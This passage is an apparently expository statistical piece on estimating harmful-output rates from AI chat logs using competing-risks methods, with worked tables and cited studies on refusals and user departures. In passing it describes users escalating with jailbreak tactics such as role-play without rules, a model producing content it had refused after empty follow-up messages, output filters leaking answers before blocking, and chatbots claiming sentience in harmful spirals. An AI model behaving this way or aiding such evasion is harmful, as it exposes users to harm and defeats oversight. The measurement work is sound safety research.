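The 3.0% is 30 harmful sessions out of 1,000. It is correct only if the 700 sessions recorded as departures really ended. If they had continued without being logged, 3.0% would be the share of sessions with an *observed* harmful output, which is smaller than the share with a harmful output. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, note that mistaking the first share for the second is common in reports of side effects in drug trials.

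For the risk if nobody left, the analyst can use the Aalen–Johansen estimator. It multiplies the probability that a session is still running and harmless when a turn begins by the hazard at that turn, and adds up the results. At the first turn, 1% of sessions turn harmful and the filter blocks 4%, so 95% would go on to the second. There, 2% turn harmful and the filter blocks 8%, so 90% of those would go on to the third, where the hazard is 5%:

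0.01 + 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.2%

This is a cumulative incidence, the probability that the event happens by a given turn when competing events can happen first. The same steps give a cumulative incidence of about 20% for blocks. The remaining 73% or so of sessions would finish the third turn without either event.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 7.8% describes a product with no departures and no filter. It fits the table's convention that the filter acts only after the model has responded and the response has received a harmless verdict. But a filter may instead stop the user's message before it reaches the model. The 40 sessions blocked at the first turn then provide no evidence about the model's first response, and the analyst should take them out of that turn's denominator. The hazards become 10/960, 10/460 and 10/180, and the risk becomes

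1 − (950/960) × (450/460) × (170/180) = 8.6%

Young and colleagues use this order, placing the competing event before the outcome in each interval. The order does not affect the 7.2%, because 10 of every 1,000 sessions that begin the first turn become harmful either way.

A fourth rate includes only sessions that either turned harmful or completed three turns without harmful output. This gives 30/200 = 15%, which is not the answer to any of the three questions. The calculation includes every session that turned harmful but leaves out harmless ones that ended early, so the rate rises when more users leave. If 85 of the 170 users who saw no harmful output had left just before their third response, the rate would have been 30/115, or 26%, with the same number of harmful outputs.

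The three useful rates depend on increasingly strong assumptions. The 3.0% rate requires only a complete log and correct verdicts. The 7.2% rate also requires that users who left would have faced the same hazards as those who stayed. The 8.6% rate requires this of blocked sessions too, which is hard to believe because the filter would have to pick sessions at random.

*Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) describes competing events as "intercepting" the event of interest. The gap between 8.6% and 7.2% implies that the filter intercepts about 16% of the sessions that would otherwise turn harmful while blocking about 20% of all sessions, so it is probably not worth installing. At the other extreme, if every block had prevented a harmful output at that turn, the risk without the filter would be about 27%.

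### Unfinished answers under a token budget

A study of mathematical reasoning shows how misleading settled cases can be in real data. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) had ten language models attempt each of 2,787 competition problems ten times, and stopped every response at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A response could finish with a correct answer or a wrong one, or hit the cap. Correct and wrong answers are competing events, because a response finishes only once. Of the 278,700 responses, 3.4% hit the cap.

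The table shows results for three of the models on the 1,387 problems held back for evaluation. The last column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hit the cap | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |

Qwen3.5 9B looks as accurate as Gemma4 31B among finished responses, although Qwen solved far fewer problems within the token cap. Gemma4 31B gave the most correct answers of all ten models but ranks fifth if unfinished responses are left out. Jiang and colleagues found that the weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while the stronger ones, apart from Gemma4 31B, more often ran out of tokens.

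Whether a response cut off at the token cap counts as censored depends on the question being asked. It is a failure for a customer who will pay for at most 4,096 tokens, but its outcome is unknown for a customer considering a larger budget. Jiang and colleagues model the probabilities of a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer at every budget up to the cap, so a customer can compare budgets without discarding unfinished responses.

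The study addresses an easier problem than an operator faces, because the cap is the same for every response and no user can leave. It therefore provides no evidence about departures. It also covers only problems whose answers a program can check.

### Matching the rate to the decision

An operator who wants to count present harm needs the 3.0% rate. A product with a million such sessions a month would have about 30,000 with a harmful output. But this rate is a poor guide to whether the system has become safer, because it also depends on how long users stay. If a more useful release halved the departure rates at the first two turns, the rate would rise from 3.0% to 4.8% even though the hazards and filter were unchanged.

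Beyersmann and colleagues describe two drug trials with this problem. Vandetanib for thyroid cancer and abiraterone for prostate cancer both delayed disease progression, so patients stayed on them longer than the comparison groups stayed on theirs. A larger proportion of patients on the two drugs had side effects, and the manufacturers counted this against the drugs in their reports to a German assessment institute. Comparisons of hazards showed no significant increase, so these patients may simply have had more time to experience side effects.

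The 7.2% figure is more useful for setting a session limit. The first turn contributes 1.0 percentage point, the second 1.9 and the third 4.3, so a two-turn limit would lower the risk from 7.2% to 2.9% for a user who always continues. In present traffic, the same limit would prevent 10 of the 30 harmful outputs, lowering the rate from 3.0% to 2.0%. An operator should look at both figures, since most users never reach the third turn.

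The rate without a filter matters when the model may run without one. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make the people who download them use its filter. The unfiltered rate is also the relevant one for choosing between two models that have so far run behind different filters.

### Cause-specific and Fine–Gray hazards

The hazards of 1%, 2% and 5% in the worked table are cause-specific hazards. Each is the probability of a harmful output at a turn among sessions that have had neither a harmful output nor a competing event. Beyersmann and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate these hazards correctly by coding competing events as censoring, without assuming anything about what would have happened after those events. They also warn against reading the result as a description of a world without competing events. The 5% is a sound estimate of the hazard at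 the third turn among sessions that reach that turn with the filter on. The analyst adds an assumption about what would have happened after competing events when combining the three hazards to get 7.8%.

The Fine–Gray model uses a different hazard that keeps blocked sessions in the denominator even though they can no longer turn harmful. The next table applies both hazard definitions to 1,000 sessions in which no user leaves early.

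| Turn | Still running | Blocked earlier | Harmful | Cause-specific hazard | Fine–Gray hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 950 | 40 | 19 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 855 | 116 | 42.75 | 5.0% | 4.4% |

At the third turn, for example, the Fine–Gray hazard is 42.75/(855 + 116) = 4.4%. Because blocked sessions stay in the denominator, these hazards give the cumulative incidence without a separate calculation for blocks. The product of one minus the hazard at each turn is 92.8%, so the cumulative incidence is 7.2%.

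The Fine–Gray model lets features multiply this hazard, as a Cox model does with an ordinary hazard. A ratio above 1 means a feature raises the share of sessions that become harmful. A feature can also raise that share by making blocks rarer, so the ratio does not show that the feature makes the AI model more dangerous at any given turn. *Competing risks and the clinical community* recommends cause-specific hazards for questions about the causes of a disease or the efficacy of a treatment, and absolute risk (here, cumulative incidence) for prognosis and medical decisions.

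Gurov accidentally confused the two. He wanted to know what makes existing lines of code disappear, but his program kept lines in the at-risk set after somebody had rewritten them. A fifth of the lines stayed in the set for an average of 1,081 days after they could no longer be deleted.

The error made longer lines, which developers rewrite more often, seem better protected as they aged. The hazard ratio for the number of tokens in a line fell from 0.755 in the first ninety days to 0.691 after a year. After the correction, it rose from 0.789 to 0.896, so the protection weakened with age. Gurov had unintentionally fitted what amounts to a Fine–Gray model. An operator whose database query keeps blocked sessions in the denominator would make the same mistake, and topics that the filter often blocks would seem to become safer as a session went on.

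Departures can distort a comparison even when the analyst uses the right hazard. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) explains that when a hazard ratio changes over time, the single ratio from a Cox model is a weighted average whose weights depend on the pattern of censoring.

Suppose a new model has the same hazard as the old one at the first two turns but twice the hazard at the third. With the departures in the worked table, the new model would produce 40 harmful outputs per 1,000 sessions and the old one 30, and a Cox model would give a hazard ratio of about 1.3. If nobody left, more sessions would reach the third turn and the ratio would be about 1.6. Two operators could therefore compare the same two models and get different ratios because their users tend to leave at different points.

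### A stricter filter with the same model

Now suppose that the operator makes the filter twice as strict, so that it blocks 8%, 16% and 20% of sessions at the three turns. The model's hazards remain at 1%, 2% and 5%. The cumulative incidence of harm, again with no departures, is

0.01 + 0.91 × 0.02 + 0.91 × 0.82 × 0.05 = 6.6%

The harmful-output rate was 7.2% before the cumulative incidence of blocks rose from about 20% to 37%. The model is no safer at any turn, but fewer sessions now reach the risky third turn. Many of the blocks may have stopped harmless conversations.

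Young and colleagues give an extreme example of the same effect, an imagined prostate cancer treatment that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. No treated patient dies of prostate cancer, so by that measure the treatment looks protective. Similarly, if a filter blocked every opening message, no session would produce harmful output.

Young and colleagues give a less drastic example from a real trial of high-dose oestrogen, in which 26 of 125 treated patients died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on placebo. But 63 treated patients died of other causes, compared with 54 on placebo, so each group had 89 deaths in total. They recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, here death from other causes. For an operator, this means publishing the share of blocked sessions next to the share of harmful ones.

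Filters can also make a Kaplan–Meier estimate more misleading for some users than for others. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, compare the cumulative incidence of an event with the risk of that event if competing events did not occur. They prove that the relative gap between the two equals the probability that a competing event comes first, among people who would otherwise have had the event of interest by that time. The gap is therefore larger for groups with more competing events.

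If the filter were twice as strict with messages in one language, and the model's hazards were the same in all languages, Kaplan–Meier would estimate the risk at 7.8% for users of every language. With the filter on and no departures, the risk would be 6.6% for users of that language and 7.2% for the rest.

Jeanselme and colleagues say that treating competing events as censoring is a flawed practice. They cite a review of 100 publications in which nearly half used Kaplan–Meier despite competing events, and a third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%. Their criticism applies to estimates of risk with the filter on. For estimates of risk without the filter, coding blocks as censoring is the right starting point, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumption that blocks are unrelated to risk.

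### The dispute over a world without blocks

Many statisticians doubt that a rate for a world without competing events is worth estimating. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, call such a world difficult to imagine and typically irrelevant to clinical practice, because nobody can eliminate every other cause of death. Gorfine and Nevo agree that imagining such a world is often impossible or uninformative. They contrast this with ordinary censoring, where it usually makes sense to ask what a study would have found if it had kept track of everyone.

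The argument for this rate is that it isolates the effect an investigator cares about. Young and colleagues point out that a treatment cannot look good by this measure merely because it causes the competing event. Similarly, a dangerous model cannot look safe merely because its filter closes sessions early. Young and colleagues add that the measure requires a well-defined way to eliminate the competing event.

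Filters meet this condition much better than deaths do. An operator can create the world without blocks by switching the filter off in a test, and then see what the model does.

The objection applies more strongly to the 7.2%, which keeps the filter but assumes that nobody leaves. Young and colleagues discuss studies of infections caught in hospital, where going home is a competing event. A hospital could delay some discharges, but it could not realistically keep every patient, including those who have recovered. Similarly, many users leave a chat because they have what they came for, and it is unclear what they would ask in two more turns. The "nobody left" rate makes more sense for users with a reason to continue, such as those whose connection dropped.

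The objection to the 8.6% is mainly that the log lacks the evidence to support it. If a filter blocks every request of a certain kind, the log contains no unfiltered sessions of that kind, so no calculation can recover what the model would have done. A test with the filter off is a much better source for this rate than a log recorded with it on.

Kawahara and colleagues prefer another comparison, the separable direct effect. The investigator divides a treatment into one part that acts on the event of interest and another that acts on the competing event, then changes only the first. In medicine this division is often hypothetical, but an AI release may actually consist of a model and a separate filter.

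Suppose a new release combines a model whose hazards are 10% higher at every turn with the filter that is twice as strict. The cumulative incidence without departures would still be 7.2%, so the release would seem to have changed nothing. With the new model and the old filter, it would be 7.9%, and we could see that the model is worse.

The division is clean only if replacing the model does not change the blocks. A filter that screens the model's responses fails this test because a different model produces different responses. A filter that screens only users' messages comes closer, but users' later messages partly depend on the model's earlier answers.

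### Endings that are hard to classify

A session that continues after a refusal stays in the at-risk set, because a later turn can still produce harmful output. *TAF-MED* defines a collapse as a safe first response followed by an unsafe one at the second or third turn. Only conversations that begin safely can collapse, so it reports a separate denominator for each model. Across all models, 61% of these conversations collapsed. An analyst who closed every conversation at its first safe response would have missed all of these collapses. If the user instead leaves after a refusal, the session ends, and the user's reason for leaving may be related to the risk.

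A block may come too late to prevent the harm. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025 with 80 politically sensitive queries in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. The services blocked some queries before the model answered and others during a web search or while the model was writing its answer. Sometimes a partial or complete answer appeared before an error message replaced it, and nearly complete answers reached the user's computer. The services blocked inputs very consistently but outputs much less so.

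The blocked material in that study was politically sensitive rather than harmful in the sense used here, but a safety filter that works on the output can have the same weakness. An analyst has to decide whether the event occurs when the model generates harmful text, when the user can read it, or only if it stays on the screen. If the concern is what users learn, a harmful answer that was readable for a few seconds should count as an event that happened before the block. If 25 of the 100 blocks in the worked table came after a readable harmful answer, the share of harmful sessions would be 5.5% instead of 3.0%.

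A model ending the chat itself is also a competing event, because the model cannot produce anything harmful in that session afterwards. The same action can be the event of interest in another study. Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, measured when an agent ended its own run.

A definition of the risk "without blocks" should state whether the model can still end chats. If the aim is to judge the model apart from its filter, the model should keep this ability, because ending a chat is part of the model's own behaviour. An operator that plans to disable the ability needs to estimate the risk without it.

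### Users who come back

A blocked user can often open a new session and try again. Suppose the 1,000 sessions in the table come from 1,000 different users, all 100 blocked users return once, and 30 of them then get a harmful output. The filter only delayed the harm for those 30. The log now has 60 harmful sessions out of 1,100, or 5.5%. The share of users who got a harmful output is 60 out of 1,000, or 6.0%, twice what it was before anyone returned.

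A session-level analysis treats a block as final and the user's next session as unrelated, so it cannot show that a blocked user later received a harmful output. Counting each user's turns continuously across sessions solves this. If a filter blocks a user at the second turn and the first response in the new session is harmful, the harm occurs at that user's third turn. A block is then no longer a competing event, because the user can still receive a harmful output later. An account ban comes closer to being one, unless the user opens another account.

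The unit of follow-up can change a result substantially. Gurov found that the median lifespan of a line of code was 1.3 years when he counted moved and rewritten lines as dead, and 3.0 years when he followed each line through its rewrites.

With a clock per user, an operator might want to compare two filters by how often blocked users later get a harmful output. Gorfine and Nevo warn against comparisons that start from a state people reach only after treatment has begun. Even if the operator assigns users to the filters at random, the blocked users in the two groups will differ. A stricter filter blocks more people with innocent requests, so a smaller share of its blocked users will later get a harmful output, even if the filter does nothing to stop determined users. A fairer comparison includes everyone assigned to each filter and measures the share who get a harmful output within a fixed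 number of turns.

Repeat sessions from the same user also make estimates less precise than they seem. A user trying to get around the safeguards may produce many similar sessions, so 1,000 sessions from 100 users can contain much less information than 1,000 sessions from 1,000 users. A similar problem arises with lines of code, because lines in one project tend to disappear together. When Gurov allowed for this by grouping lines by project, his confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. An operator should likewise group sessions by user.

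## When leaving is related to risk

Two of the rates calculated from the worked table, 7.2% and 7.8%, assume that users who left would have faced the same hazards as users who stayed. But some reasons for leaving also affect the chance of a harmful output. Someone who wants a recipe leaves after getting it, while someone trying to get around the safeguards may rephrase the same request for twenty turns. In that case, the sessions that end early are mostly safe. If people with dangerous requests instead give up at the first refusal, the sessions that end early are mostly risky.

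### Independent and informative censoring

Censoring is independent when sessions that stop after a given turn would have gone on to produce harmful outputs at the same rate as sessions that have produced none by that turn and continue. Random connection faults meet this condition.

Independence given recorded covariates is a weaker condition. Covariates are facts the operator has about each session, such as its topic or whether the model has refused a request. Users may leave some kinds of session more often than others, as long as leaving is unrelated to risk among sessions with the same recorded covariates. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, gives the example of a cancer study in which tumour grade affects both how long patients live and whether they drop out. If dropping out is unrelated to survival among patients with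 the same grade, an analyst who knows the grades can still estimate survival correctly.

Authors use different terms for these conditions. Lillelund and colleagues call the stronger one "random" censoring and the weaker one "independent" censoring. Many authors state neither condition. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% used performance measures that did not match their aims, often without stating any assumption about censoring.

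Informative attrition means that sessions end early in a way related to the harm they would have produced had they continued. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a medical version. Patients whose drug is not working well may move to another hospital, so the clinic loses track of people who were especially likely to stop taking the drug. Similarly, a user who gets a refusal may leave for another chatbot.

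Kaplan–Meier requires slightly less than full independence between leaving and risk. *On the assumption of independent right censoring* (Overgaard and Hansen, 2019) proves that the estimate approaches the true survival function if and only if the hazard among subjects still under observation equals the true hazard at all times. This condition can hold even when users who leave differ from those who stay, because errors can cancel. For example, users who leave after the first turn might have faced an unusually high hazard at the third turn, while those who leave after the second might have faced an unusually low one.

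The overall curve could then be correct but forecast poorly for a session in progress. It would overstate the third-turn risk of sessions that continue past the first turn, because the users with the highest third-turn hazard have already left. An operator deciding when to step into a running session therefore needs the users who leave and those who stay to have the same risk of harmful output in later turns.

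### Persistent and casual users

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sessions come from persistent users, who face a hazard of 5% at every turn, and 800 come from casual users, who face 0.5%. There is no filter. If everyone stayed for three turns, the risk would be

0.2 × (1 − 0.95³) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.995³) = 0.2 × 14.3% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 4.0%

Now suppose that half of the remaining casual users leave after each turn, while all the persistent users stay. The counts below are averages, so some are fractions.

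| Turn | Persistent at risk | Casual at risk | Harmful | Hazard | Kaplan–Meier survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 14.0 | 1.40% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 190 | 398 | 11.5 | 1.95% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 180.5 | 198 | 10.0 | 2.65% | 94.1% |

At the first turn, 10 persistent and 4 casual sessions turn harmful, which leaves 190 and 796. Half of the 796 casual users then leave, so 588 sessions begin the second turn. Of these, 5% of the 190 and 0.5% of the 398 turn harmful, or 11.5 in all. The third row follows in the same way. Kaplan–Meier puts the three-turn risk at

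1 − 0.9860 × 0.9805 × 0.9735 = 5.9%

which is almost half as high again as the true 4.0%.

If half of the persistent users leave after each turn and the casual users stay, the error goes the other way.

| Turn | Persistent at risk | Casual at risk | Harmful | Hazard | Kaplan–Meier survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 14.0 | 1.40% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 95 | 796 | 8.7 | 0.98% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 45.1 | 792 | 6.2 | 0.74% | 96.9% |

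The estimated risk is now 3.1%. The users and the model are the same in both tables, and only the mix of sessions in the at-risk set differs. At the third turn, persistent users would make up 19% of that set if nobody left, but they make up 48% when casual users leave and 5% when persistent users leave.

Kaplan–Meier therefore overstates the risk when the users who leave are safer than those who stay, and understates it when they are riskier. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, found the same pattern in a population of five equal groups with death rates in the ratio 1 to 5. When true survival was 40%, Kaplan–Meier estimated it at 48% if the groups with higher death rates also dropped out faster, and at 32% if they dropped out more slowly. About two thirds of the subjects were censored in each case.

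When casual users leave, the estimated hazard nearly doubles between the first turn and the third, although no user's hazard changes. In a test with one fixed limit, if each user's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay level. Departures like these can make it rise, so a rising hazard in a chat log does not by itself show that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

The size of the bias depends on how differently the groups behave. If 50% of casual users and 40% of persistent users left after each turn, the estimate would be 4.4%, fairly close to the truth. Slud and Rubinstein saw marked errors only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to risk. They also checked real records of 167 prostate cancer patients who died of cardiovascular causes, counting fatal heart attacks as the event and fatal strokes and embolisms as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate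 was always within 0.6 percentage points of one that accounted for age, blood pressure and other patient characteristics.

Such agreement is reassuring only about the recorded characteristics, and a large share of chat sessions end very early. In the worked table, 49% end at the first turn without a harmful output. *Pitfalls of practicing cancer epidemiology in resource-limited settings* describes similar losses. The study followed patients with Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, in five African countries and lost track of almost half within two years. Deaths were probably more common among the missing patients, and the researchers called their Kaplan–Meier estimate "essentially uninterpretable".

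### When departures do no harm

If half of all users left after each turn regardless of type, Kaplan–Meier would give the correct 4.0%. The only drawback would be lower precision, because the log would contain about 24 harmful outputs instead of 40.

Departures related to risk also don't bias the estimate if the operator has recorded the variable that links them to risk. Suppose the log marks each user as persistent or casual. Kaplan–Meier then gives 14.3% for persistent users and 1.5% for casual users, whichever group leaves early. Weighting these by each group's initial share of sessions, 20% and 80%, gives 4.0% again. Real covariates are rarely this informative, and an operator with many of them needs the reweighting methods in the next section.

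Measuring the share of sessions that turned harmful before they ended, like the 3.0% in the worked table, does not require assuming that leaving is independent of risk. Here the share is about 36 per 1,000 when casual users leave and 29 per 1,000 when persistent users leave, and both figures are correct. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reports a count of this kind. It classified 36,288 of 2.2 million logged conversations, or 1.6%, as successful jailbreaks because both the user's and the model's messages scored as toxic. The count does not estimate what longer conversations would have produced.

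*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) points out that the classical literature usually states its assumptions about censoring without separating the kinds of event that cause it. An analyst who assumes independent censoring in a chat log may therefore be making one assumption about dropped connections and a much less plausible one about users who gave up.

Even a fixed end date can cause bias if the mix of users changes over time. Slud and Rubinstein considered medical studies in which censoring occurred only because the study ended, but high-risk patients tended to join late. An operator that follows users across sessions could face the same problem if a jailbreak spread online in the final week. The new users would be riskier than the rest and have the fewest recorded turns. Slud and Rubinstein found noticeable bias only when the trend in patient risk was strong and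 censoring was heavy.

### Why the log cannot settle the question

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that an operator cannot tell from the times and types of endings alone whether attrition is informative, however many sessions there are. The log from the example in which casual users leave shows why.

| Turn | At risk | Harmful | User leaves |
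|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.0 | 398 |
| 2 | 588 | 11.5 | 198 |
| 3 | 378.5 | 10.0 | – |

We know that two kinds of user produced these counts and that the true risk is 4.0%. But a population of identical users could have produced the same counts. Suppose everyone faces hazards of 1.40%, 1.95% and 2.65%, and an unharmed user leaves at random with probability 40% after the first turn and 34% after the second. The expected counts would be the same in every cell, and the true risk would be 5.9%. No statistical test of these counts can favour one explanation over the other, because both predict the same data.

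The same construction works for any log. It assumes that every session faces the observed hazard at each turn, and that sessions leave at random with a probability equal to the observed share of departures. The resulting model has independent censoring and fits the log perfectly. Tsiatis concluded that a good fit does not confirm independence, and he criticised studies that reported a good fit with satisfaction.

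His own example has two causes of death, with potential death times t₁ and t₂. The probability of escaping the first cause until t₁ and the second until t₂ is

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

where δ makes the two times dependent. With only the first cause present, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). An analyst who assumes independence would instead calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2). With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the true chance of surviving ten units of time is 37% and the calculated one is 14%, although the calculation reproduces the observed deaths exactly.

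Covariates are more useful for refuting independence between leaving and risk than for confirming it. The dermatology guide advises researchers who suspect informative censoring to check whether the things that predict loss to follow-up also predict the event. If persistent users both leave later and produce more harmful outputs, departures are not independent of risk overall. But even if no recorded covariate predicts both, an unrecorded one might, such as the user's intentions, since the operator sees only what the user types.

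*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) offers a partial way around Tsiatis's result. It sets out conditions under which covariates make the problem solvable for proportional hazards and accelerated-failure-time models. But the extra information comes from the assumed form of the model, which can fail, as proportional hazards did in Li and colleagues' tests.

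Overgaard and Hansen conclude that any evidence for or against the assumption has to come from outside the record of when and how subjects left. For chat logs, this means finding out why users leave or observing some sessions that would otherwise go unseen.

### What researchers know about why users leave

Logs rarely record why a user left. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system about something they might buy. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant later message. In the other 18, no user explicitly said they had bought anything or given up. Most of these records would look the same whether the customer was satisfied or frustrated.

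Experimenters have slightly more evidence, because they can compare dropout between groups. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI agent, lost 254 (29%) of the 870 people who passed its first attention check. Dropout did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.064), and the paper interprets this as a sign that dropout was unrelated to treatment. A result so close to the usual threshold is weak support, and even equal dropout rates would not show that the people who left each condition resembled those who stayed. Stronger evidence is that 199 of the 254 never had a conversation, so the agent's responses could not have driven them away.

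*EmoHarbor* (2026) tested emotional-support chatbots with simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Many of these users ended the chat early, mainly because the support was not helping, and they generally stayed longer with better models. If unhelpful support tends to come with harmful responses, the riskier sessions in a log of such chats would end first, and Kaplan–Meier would understate the risk. But these users were simulated, and real people may be more or less patient.

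*EmoHarbor* also reports that the quality of one chatbot, Doubao-Pro, declined only slightly as conversations went on. The later averages cover only conversations that lasted that long. Since users tended to leave when support failed, the decline might have been steeper if everyone had stayed.

Real chats can show the opposite pattern, with riskier conversations lasting longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient also predicted conversations more than 50% longer.

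If chatbot messages like these count as harmful, the riskier sessions in such a log last longer, and Kaplan–Meier would overstate the risk for users as a whole. Moore and colleagues suggest that the topics may encourage overuse or result from it, and that safeguards may degrade over many turns. Selection could also contribute, because people who want a romantic exchange may be more likely to keep talking. All 19 people had reported harm, so their chats can't be used to estimate how often this happens among ordinary users.

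### The RAW study of refusals

A refusal is one of the few possible causes of a user leaving that a log records. But comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer is misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. An experiment is also difficult, because the operator would have to answer some dangerous requests on purpose.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the randomness in language models' output. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, so near-identical prompts in an existing log are close to a natural experiment. One request for a cartoon script in which a character hypnotizes her cousin appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once.

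Kireyev took 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research demonstration site, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that served OpenAI models. He kept only the opening prompts that a moderation tool gave at least a slight risk score. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first response.

The main estimate uses the prompt's content and risk score to predict the chance that the model refuses, and the chance that the user continues after a refusal or after an answer. For each conversation in which the model refused, the method takes 1 if the user continued or 0 if the user left, and subtracts the predicted chance of continuing after an answer. In one of the nine refusals of the cartoon script, that chance was 29% and the user left, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 29 percentage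 points. The method then averages these differences and corrects the average for prediction errors, using conversations in which the model answered and giving most weight to prompts that the model usually refuses.

Four of the models appear in two collections of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and collection. Thirteen of these combinations had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate.

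| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
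| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala 13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

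In seven of the thirteen cases, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. These effects are large given that most users would have left anyway. For the original GPT-4, Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of the users who got a refusal would have continued if they had got an answer, but only about 17% did.

The six unclear results differ in how much they rule out. For GPT-4.1 mini, any average loss was probably below one point. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that refusals could have made users either more or less likely to leave.

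Adjusting for the prompt changed the results substantially for some models. Koala's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment. Kireyev explains that refusals occur mostly on risky prompts, and users who send those prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does.

He also had a language model classify what users wrote next. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request. The share was even higher after an answer, at 89% across all thirteen cases, since people often refine a request. Escalation, meaning jailbreak tactics such as asking the model to play a character without rules, differed more clearly. It made up 19.5% of messages after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer.

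Another 41% of the follow-ups to GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were empty messages, which prompt the model to respond again. In a spot check, the model often produced the content it had just refused.

Some apparent departures may be restarts. In the three largest WildChat sets, about four fifths of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address, so a user could have abandoned one chat and pasted the prompt into another. When Kireyev compared only pairs from different users, the effect remained for both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, but the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly disappeared.

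The method still assumes that nothing outside the prompt's measured content and risk score affects both refusals and departures. In six of the thirteen cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven. Vicuna 13B's effect was no longer significant when a different classifier labelled the refusals.

The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, so the models are old. Many of the users were enthusiasts or testers, and the study covers only the first chance to leave. The percentages should not be applied to a current consumer product.

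### What refusals could do to an estimate

Kireyev's results show that a model's responses can change who remains in the at-risk set. He did not measure later harm, so we can't tell from his results which way this biases a harmful-output rate.

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 opening requests and answers the other 900 harmlessly. Users continue 30% of the time after an answer and 15% of the time after a refusal. For users who got an answer, the hazard at the second turn is 0.5%, whether they stay or leave. The table compares two possibilities for the users who got a refusal.

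| Hazard for the 15 who stay | Hazard the 85 who leave would have faced | Estimated hazard at turn 2 | Hazard if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.74% | 0.95% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.53% | 0.84% |

The estimate is too low if everyone who gets a refusal is equally risky, because too many risky sessions drop out of the log, and too high if only determined users stay. Both rows have the same refusals and departures.

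Recording refusals would solve the problem in the 5% case, because leavers and stayers have the same hazard once the analyst separates refusals from answers. It would not be enough in the other case, where the 15 and the 85 still differ in persistence. Users escalate more often after refusals, which makes some selection of this kind plausible, but refusals may also provoke escalation in users who would otherwise have asked politely. An operator can measure the hazard among the 15 who stay but not among the other 85, because the log contains no second response for them.

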